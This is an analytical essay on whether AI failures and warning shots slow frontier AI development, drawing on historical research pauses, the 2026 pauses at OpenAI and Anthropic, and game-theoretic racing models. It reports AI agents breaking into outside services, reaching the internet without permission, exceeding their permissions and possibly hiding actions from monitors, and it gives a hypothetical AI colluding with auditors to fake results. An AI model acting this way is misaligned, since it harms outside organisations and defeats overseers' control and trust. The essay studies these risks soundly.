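In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974, before anyone had been harmed, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded, and it began to relax the rules within three years.

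The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and 23 months passed between Berg's letter and the government's rules. The pause doesn't seem to have held the field back for long, since scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin by 1978 and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. The size of the slowdown is unknown because nobody can count the experiments that researchers would otherwise have done.

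Asilomar shows that researchers can slow down without an accident, but the main reason not to generalize from it is that the field was small. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many relied on the same public funders, and hardly any had a product to sell. Scientists also had a reason to regulate themselves before politicians regulated them. To slow down in a similar way, AI companies would have to give up far more money and trust their competitors to do the same.

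Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study it, has been paused several times. In 2012, after two teams made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, flu researchers stopped some of their work for about a year. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government halted funding for certain studies of influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. About four months before the halt began, mistakes at a government laboratory had potentially exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, though none fell ill.

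COVID-19 was far more harmful. Estimates of excess deaths range from 15 million to 35 million, and many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. Yet the US government did not publish a major new policy on risky pathogen research until May 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began. In May 2025, before the policy had taken full effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it. He also ordered them to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend other federally funded work of this kind until new rules were ready.

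Nobody has settled where the virus came from. If it spread naturally from animals, the pandemic was not a gain-of-function accident, and a weak response would be unsurprising. The 2025 order also came less than four months after a change of president, so politics may explain its timing better than the pandemic does. Still, a few laboratory mistakes that killed nobody led to a funding pause within months, while the next pause came five years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions. By 2014, scientists had been arguing over the ferret experiments for almost three years, so officials had a well-developed proposal available. They also had no doubt about what had caused the laboratory mistakes.

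### Would an AI-assisted pandemic slow AI down?

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI development have tried to predict which warning shots would produce an effective response. A 2026 framework lists eight conditions. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone starts with help from an AI system.

| Condition | Meaning | Would the pandemic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes |
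| Timely | It leaves enough time to prevent something worse | Doubtful |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly enough to create a shared moment | Disputed |
| Unexpected | People have to reconsider what they believed | Disputed |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, whether or not it did | Probably not |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development | Probably not |
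| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Depends on earlier preparation |

Attribution is the first serious difficulty. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they have never settled where the 1918 influenza began. Finding out whether an AI system had helped design a virus would be even harder, because such a virus need not look different from any other. The best evidence might be the attacker's conversations with the system. But the company running the system might have deleted them or choose not to disclose them, and the attacker could have split the work between several accounts and models. A careful attacker would avoid monitored services and run an openly available model on a private computer.

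Even if investigators proved that AI had helped cause a disaster, people might not want less of it. Companies might respond by building better AI for defence, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon example. Governments might decide to strengthen pandemic defences and leave AI development alone, but they may not do even that. After COVID-19, they did surprisingly little about fairly simple measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air.

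A severe pandemic might slow the work of governments for years while slowing AI research much less. In a fast takeoff, the point of no return could pass while ministers were still dealing with hospitals and shortages.

DeLeo and colleagues think COVID-19 profoundly affected Congress and the media but was not a classic focusing event, because it unfolded over months, experts had expected something like it, and it wasn't confined to one place. This gives reason to doubt that a pandemic is obviously sudden and unexpected, as the framework's proponents believe. By early 2021, COVID-19 had killed over two million people, but governments had not yet learned lessons they could readily apply to similar dangers. An AI-assisted pandemic could follow the same course, causing so many local emergencies that no single moment would make people ask how it had started.

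The eight conditions are hard to meet together. If an event had a 70 percent chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only about 6 percent of the time. In practice the conditions are correlated, since a sudden event is more likely to be visceral. They also don't seem strictly necessary. The pause before Asilomar followed no event, and the laboratory mistakes of 2014 were hardly visceral for the general public. In both cases, the people who could stop the work were few and already worried. The conditions seem more useful for predicting when an accident will move a whole society than when it will move a small group with the power to act.

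### Backlash or dependence?

Some researchers expect accidents to have a much larger effect. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that large, visible accidents or credible near misses could slow the step from human-level AI to superintelligence by changing public opinion, liability and regulation. Further scaling might then become politically, legally or commercially infeasible even if it remained technically possible and affordable. Part of their reasoning is that governments have begun to require evaluations and incident reports for the most capable models, and some companies have policies under which they might pause. After an accident, officials could tighten existing rules, as American nuclear regulators did when they stopped granting licences in 1979.

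This argument is about what could happen, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how important it is. They add that economic and military competition might override any pressure to slow down. But an accident can slow AI down without persuading the public to give it up, if it makes insurers, courts or licensing officials unwilling to let the next system through, and the more pessimistic view can miss this.

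Slow takeoff could itself weaken the response, according to an argument made in 2020. If AI improves gradually, people will be using very capable systems long before any of them could cause a global catastrophe. A disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might then make strict safety rules seem normal, but people may be more likely to come to see warnings as alarmist, because each improvement without a catastrophe gives them some reason to expect the next one to be safe too. They would also come to depend on AI. Societies have sometimes abandoned technologies, but mostly when the harm was visible and continuing or when they had little to lose by giving the technology up.

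Gradual progress may also give researchers no obvious point at which to stop and check for danger. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others later checked whether experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN could cause a catastrophe. Each project had a clear moment when someone would set off the bomb or switch on the machine. If AI systems improve in many small steps, researchers may take each step without reviewing it as carefully.

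A slow takeoff may therefore produce more warnings but less response to each, and the total response could be smaller. To take invented figures, suppose that eight failures in a slow takeoff each reduce the pace of progress by 3 percent, while a single failure in a faster one shocks governments into reducing it by 30 percent. The eight failures together reduce the pace by about 22 percent, less than the single failure does. The conclusion of the 2020 argument is still that slow takeoff is probably safer overall, because developers who move in small steps have a better chance of catching problems and outsiders have more time to impose controls.

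The point about dependence seems weaker than the one about dismissal. Japan depended heavily on nuclear power and still closed its reactors, although it could replace them by importing more fuel. Slowing AI development would not require anyone to give up the systems they already used. American utilities stopped ordering reactors but kept running the ones they had. Dependence would make it very hard to ban existing AI, but less hard to delay the next model. It would still make a delay harder if businesses had planned around constant improvement or if a rival country went ahead.

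### How large a response, and how late?

The speed of the response in these cases depended mostly on who had to act. Officials who already had the power to withhold approval or money did so within months, as with American reactor licences in 1979, the funding pause of 2014 and most of the Japanese closures. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, even though Congress had been debating the subject for years. New American rules on pathogen research took more than four years. If a failure occurred halfway through a two-year AI takeoff, officials would have time to withhold approval or money, but a law that took 17 months would come too late.

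Responses varied even more in size, from hardly any effect on American reactor orders to the closure of a country's entire reactor fleet. An average would therefore be misleading. If one accident in five halves the pace of a technology and the other four do nothing, the average reduction is 10 percent, but none of the five accidents has that effect. It is more realistic to expect most AI warning shots to change the pace very little and a few to change it a lot, especially where a regulator can already stop work or investment is already weakening.

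Accidents can also take longer to slow a technology when work is already under way. American reactors kept opening for more than a decade after Three Mile Island because their owners had already spent so much on them. AI companies might similarly keep using data centres they had paid for, so a rule against building more would do little at first. A rule against large training runs could take effect much sooner because a company can stop a run in a day, though it could restart the run almost as quickly once people were less alarmed.

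## Have AI failures slowed AI development so far?

AI failures hardly slowed AI development before 2026. In the second half of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their work several times, and some of these decisions were clearly responses to failures. Failures can therefore slow AI development, but most of the pauses were short and all were partial, and they have probably delayed the most capable systems by days or weeks rather than months.

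### Failures that changed little

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, threatened users and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, then began to relax the limit within a week. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI deleted the posts and presented a more capable model the following day. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned their accounts and released a stronger model less than two weeks after the report.

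In all three cases the company dealt with the immediate problem and carried on. This is weak evidence about how companies respond to serious failures, because none of these events required a pause to fix. Campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it would have achieved little. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He thinks researchers could use a pause to study them now.

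### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main failures and pauses of 2026. Several involve agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

| Date | What happened | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Some training of new models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
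| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by task |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model reached the internet without permission | Training and most internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
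| 28 September | The press reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed internal safety tests | The model's release, planned for October | For good, but a successor came out on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay and said no incident had caused it | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

The July attack reached Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later admitted in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

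OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked other tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the behaviour they want, usually after pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

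OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

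The attack on Hugging Face was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for the August slowdown. The other was that tests of Astra's capabilities had found it might have critical hacking ability, so OpenAI might have tightened its security in August even without the July attack.

Anthropic's failures were similar but less severe. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that misconfigured tests caused the breaches, which dated back to April. A month after disclosing them, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

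OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company found the problem on 20 September and resumed training on 1 October. In between, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break through its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

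Outside reviewers were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

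Customers would hardly have noticed the September pause. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, while training of its most capable models was on hold. The company had presumably finished training the models it released before the pause began. A training pause mostly delays models that are still months from release, so these releases don't prove that the pause had no effect.

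Failed safety tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but only briefly delayed the release of a more powerful model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after deciding to shelve the earlier model. The new model came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. It was the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

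### Harm outside the company and tests inside it

Only two of the cases in the table, the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models, clearly harmed outside organisations, though both began in tests. The finding about Astra and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra took place inside OpenAI and harmed nobody. The September failure is harder to classify. OpenAI attributed the pause to its research model, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected it to agents' probing of American government websites over the summer. If the Associated Press is right, embarrassment over a public failure may have contributed to the pause.

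Private tests seem to have led to responses about as large as those that followed public harm. Warning shots have to be public, so they are only part of what can slow AI development. But outsiders mostly hear about private failures when a company chooses to disclose them, and a company may be more willing to do that if it can also announce that it has acted. Failures that companies noticed and ignored would be missing from the record, so the known cases may exaggerate how often companies respond to their own tests.

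In his September essay, Amodei, who runs a competing company, gave the July attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one in July, could take over much of the internet. He urged every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, had also called for a slower pace.

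Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first of these. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development.

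The releases that followed do not look much like a slowdown. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic (9 November), Google (10, 12 and 18 November) and OpenAI (17 November). In August, the technology writer M. G. Siegler had described the frontier as "sort of paused", though he noted that the companies had made no formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The comparison is imperfect because nothing stopped an AI company from overtaking.

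Anthropic's delay at the end of November is the longest and the hardest to interpret. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Taken literally, this means the delay was not a response to a failure. But it could still be a late response to the July attack, given how much weight Amodei had placed on it in September. In that case, the response came about four months after the attack.

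Anthropic may also have had other motives for the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower pace would benefit AI companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, and investors may prefer a company with a clearer path to profit. Its safety reasons may still have been sincere, but it might have delayed for a while without them, or found the delay easier to accept because it also saved money.

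### What governments did

In 2026, AI companies slowed their own frontier development more than any government did. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes it for encouraging steps similar to the outside evaluators he proposed. Such evaluators could make a future pause easier to verify, but the accord doesn't require a pause.

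Trump had rejected the idea a few days before the signing, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His government did agree with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help each country learn from the other's failures, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

American states have done more than Congress to regulate AI, but their main laws are not responses to the failures of 2026. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and New York finalised its own by April 2026, to take effect in January 2027. These laws cover things such as safety plans and incident reports, and neither limits the pace of progress, though lawmakers could still tighten them after the next failure.

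Lawmakers in Congress called for new measures after the summer's incidents, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a House Democrat. Amodei wants federal law to require audits and to let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model that doesn't meet safety standards. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to change. The political response may just be late, since five months is not long for a legislature. The Oil Pollution Act took more than three times as long.

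In July 2026, American officials had no power over AI training comparable to their power over reactor licences in 1979. Only companies could act within weeks, and they stood to lose the most by doing so. The law may also have discouraged them from slowing down together. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel.

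### How much time did the pauses cost?

One common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the length doubles roughly every four months, or 122 days. If a pause lasts t days and stops a share f of the progress a company would otherwise have made, it costs

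f × t / 122 doublings.

A complete two-week stop therefore reduces progress by about 0.11 of a doubling. The real pauses were partial, but nobody outside the companies knows how much work stopped, so the last column assumes that progress slowed by a quarter during them.

| Pause | Length | Doublings lost if all progress stopped | Doublings lost if a quarter stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 0.11 | 0.03 |
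| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic, November to January | 42 days or more | 0.34 | 0.09 |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Even if all its progress had stopped on those days, it would have lost only about a fifth of a doubling. If a quarter of its progress had stopped, it would have lost about six days of progress. The hold on its largest run could have set OpenAI back more. If that hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, it lasted 39 days. That is almost a third of a doubling, but OpenAI would have lost that much only if nothing else it did in those weeks improved its models.

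Anthropic's figure is the largest because its delay is the longest, but pretraining is only one stage of development. Smaller-scale research has continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. The company is also moving more than a hundred additional employees into safety and related work, which could slow its progress on capabilities for longer than the delay lasts. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and so a weaker source, says Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models.

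These figures show how much time each company lost, and the frontier as a whole probably lost less. If OpenAI is one week ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for two weeks, the competitor catches up after the first week and the frontier starts moving again. The frontier is delayed by one week at most, however long OpenAI pauses. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a lead of a few months, a company that paused for several weeks could delay the frontier by the full length of its pause, but when two companies are almost level, a pause by one of them may hardly delay the frontier at all.

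Permanent safeguards may eventually slow AI development more than the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers. If the company's total computation stays the same, it can do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. If the monitoring covered all its research and progress fell in proportion, OpenAI would lose about 0.17 of a doubling every four months, more than it lost in August. The actual loss must be much smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of the company's computation, but it will continue after the pauses end.

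Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, a wait of that length, repeated with each generation, could slow progress far more than anything companies did in 2026.

By the end of November, the failures had probably delayed frontier AI development by between almost nothing and a month, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. By comparison, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

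### Why the delay is hard to see in the data

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024, so the index shows no sign of a slowdown.

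Epoch's scores could hardly have shown a slowdown by then. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress amount to about half a point. Two editions of Epoch's table differ by 0.4 points on a single model, so the effect of a two-week delay would be barely larger than an ordinary revision. Astra is also a poor test of the pauses, because OpenAI was already evaluating it by 7 August and had probably done most of its training before July. Even Anthropic's six-week pause would amount to only about 1.6 points, and the effect would not show up until its next model came out.

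Other measures also have problems. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026. The companies' own test results suggest that progress continued after the pauses. According to Playtech, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic claims that its November flagship scored 69.9 percent on a difficult software test, up from 62.3 percent for the model it released in September. But companies usually choose which results to publish, and neither comparison shows how good the models would have been without a pause.

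The main difficulty is that the baseline may have changed at the same time. Amodei says AI began to advance much faster around the summer, just before the pauses started. The index would look almost exactly as it does now if progress would otherwise have sped up from 14 to 18 points a year and the pauses reduced it to 16, or if the pauses had done nothing. Comparing companies that paused with companies that didn't might help, but they differ in many other ways and learn from each other's methods. Release dates are no better a guide, since a company can release a finished model early or late for commercial reasons.

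### Faster progress and more failures at once

In the simplest version of the warning link, failures should be rare when progress is rapid. But in 2026, progress was rapid and failures were frequent. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. This pattern looks more like the earlier calculation in which failures come with each new capability.

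The warning link could still hold, because it concerns the total number of failures, not the yearly rate. The 100 notifications don't show a sudden jump in failures, since OpenAI began a broad review after July and found activity it might otherwise have missed. Both trends are probably due in part to agents that can work alone for a long time, which can speed up AI research but also do more damage when they ignore their instructions.

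Whatever the cause, the acceleration seems to have mattered more than the response. If progress is 10 percent faster for a year, AI reaches a given level about five weeks sooner, which would more than cancel a one-month delay.

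## How can warning shots fail to slow development, or speed it up?

A warning shot may convince everyone that AI is dangerous without slowing anyone down. Competitors may fear losing to each other more than they fear a disaster. Developers may fix the visible fault and then trust their systems more, and people may get used to failures that end harmlessly. Even if a warning leads to a pause, the pause may speed up later progress.

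### Racing

The starkest model of racing comes from David Tan, a finance researcher, who first posted *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025. Two countries compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, a disaster costs each country D. Their expected payoffs are:

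Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country compares leading with following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Leading is better whenever V is above

preemption threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which doesn't contain D at all. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above

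survival threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". A country in this region expects to lose by deploying AGI, but it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

As an invented example, suppose V is 30, I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is zero, so the winner takes everything. A warning shot then convinces both countries that a disaster would cause a loss of 200 instead of 100.

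| Cost of disaster to each | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | V from 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 200 | −26 | −40 | 14 | V from 12.5 to 62.5 |

Both countries are more frightened, but neither has any more reason to wait.

A warning shot can speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Each then sees deploying first as a way to protect the world, and the worse the disaster would be, the more that protection is worth. The preemption threshold falls to 6.25 when the disaster's severity, D, is 100, and to zero when D is 200. Both countries can act on this belief, even though they can't both be right. Tan gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective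 to companies whose systems he considered misaligned.

The same reasoning works in reverse for a country or company that has just caused a failure. If it concludes that its own system is the less safe one, which swaps the two probabilities, its threshold rises to 20 when D is 100. A warning shot might therefore slow the developer responsible and encourage its rivals. Tan assumes that people learn from a warning how bad a disaster would be, but they may learn that one is more likely. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for both countries, the preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, because the winner gets no prize if its AGI is unsafe, so even in this model some warnings slow deployment a little.

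Tan proposes two rules that would make the harm from a disaster count in a country's decision to deploy AGI. Under a liability rule, a developer would deposit money before deploying and lose it if the developer had no independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out. A deposit of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, would make each country wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses, which raises the threshold in the example from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. The second rule would guarantee the follower a share of the benefits. In the example, a 40 percent share would have the same effect as the 2D deposit, and at 50 percent nobody would gain by going first. A warning shot could slow the race by persuading governments to adopt either rule.

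The assumption that both sides suffer equally is realistic for human extinction but much less so for smaller disasters. A company whose system causes a serious accident may face lawsuits and lose customers while its competitors do not. Tan leaves unequal harm to later work. The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster, is more doubtful. If both countries in the example held back, each would get zero, which is better than −6 or −20. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so restraint by one side only lets the other win. His model is therefore more convincing for the final decision to deploy than for the years of development before it.

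*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models those years. Two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises steadily. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In this model, slowing down reduces that risk, so the loss from a disaster no longer cancels out when a company chooses its speed.

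Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The result depends on λ, the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad as the changing risk of disaster during a permanent race.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
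- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, the companies may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one example, these limits are 0.5 and 1. A warning shot that raised both companies' estimate of λ from 0.4 to 0.9 would make mutual restraint possible but not guarantee it. One that raised the estimate to 1.1 would give a leader reason to slow down even against a rival that always raced.

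Companies that would have slowed down after an early warning might not do so if it comes late in a fast takeoff. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long, and remains so dangerous in the meantime, that the leader keeps racing. Secrecy can also undermine restraint, because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may therefore last only if rivals find out about each other's progress quickly.

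*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governments. In its model, a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays little part, the outcome depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of winning. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both countries may race or both may pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

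Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see the cost as high, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and the creation of safety institutes. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, in the model, a frightening enough warning could put a pause in a country's own interest.

People may not weigh danger as carefully as any of these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, but the data didn't support the expectation that people would behave differently at these levels. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. The risk fell only on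 the person who took it, so Tan's cancellation can't explain the result. The result is a reason to doubt that liability alone would restrain competitors, although people may behave differently when the stakes are real.

### Patching

Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing it, and a successful fix can make them less cautious. Sammy Martin, who has studied AI takeover scenarios, uses "hackability" to mean how far people can correct AI misbehaviour with case-by-case fixes, such as better monitoring or small changes to training. In a fast takeoff, hackability hardly matters because nobody has time for repeated corrections. He argues that a slow takeoff is safer when hackability is very high or very low than when it is in between.

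If fixes work at every level of capability, developers can correct each problem as it appears and end up with safe systems. If fixes never work, failures keep happening, and people may slow or stop development until somebody finds a real solution. The more dangerous case is when fixes work only on weaker systems, because repairing the problem after each warning shot makes people more confident. They release more systems and give them more authority, until they build one that nobody can correct.

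A warning shot can speed up deployment if people fix the visible failure and wrongly conclude that they have solved the underlying problem. In one scenario, an AI running a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter, although the factory has earned nothing. The owners improve the audits and the fraud stops. But if the AI still aims only to look profitable, a more capable version may find a way around the new audits, and by then it may be running many more factories.

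Martin suspects that current methods lead towards this middle case, because developers train AI systems to produce results that look good to human judges, which works only while the judges can tell good results from bad ones. His argument also depends on developers treating a repair as evidence that they can control future systems, which they don't have to do. A repair can reveal the underlying cause, and a slow takeoff leaves more time to look for it. Some fixes also block a whole class of failures. OpenAI made such a fix when it cut its frontier training off from the live internet, although agents that would misuse a connection might still do so if they regained one.

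The end of the U where fixes never work is also less safe than it looks. Failures there could do serious damage before anyone stops development. An AI adviser might mislead a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons might attack cities before soldiers could disable them. Each disaster would weaken society, so an AI system would need less ability to take over. Systems that hide their aims might produce no warnings.

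It is uncertain whether people would stop developing AI after repeated alarms. Governments built nuclear weapons but didn't keep using them whenever doing so might have given them a temporary advantage. Yet countries kept burning fossil fuels after scientists found plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. AI is more like nuclear weapons if the harm comes quickly and falls on those who caused it, and more like fossil fuels if the profits come first and the damage is gradual and falls on everyone. Failures of uncorrectable systems would therefore be most likely to lead people to stop development if they happened early and openly and harmed the developers.

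### Habituation

If failures keep ending harmlessly, each new one may alarm people less. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI an idea that Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the Challenger disaster. Normalisation of deviance happens when an organisation breaks a safety rule, suffers no disaster, and gradually comes to see the breach as normal. This can happen without recklessness, because everyone may sincerely believe the practice is safe.

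Before 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each successful flight made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas managers had previously been required to show that it was safe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

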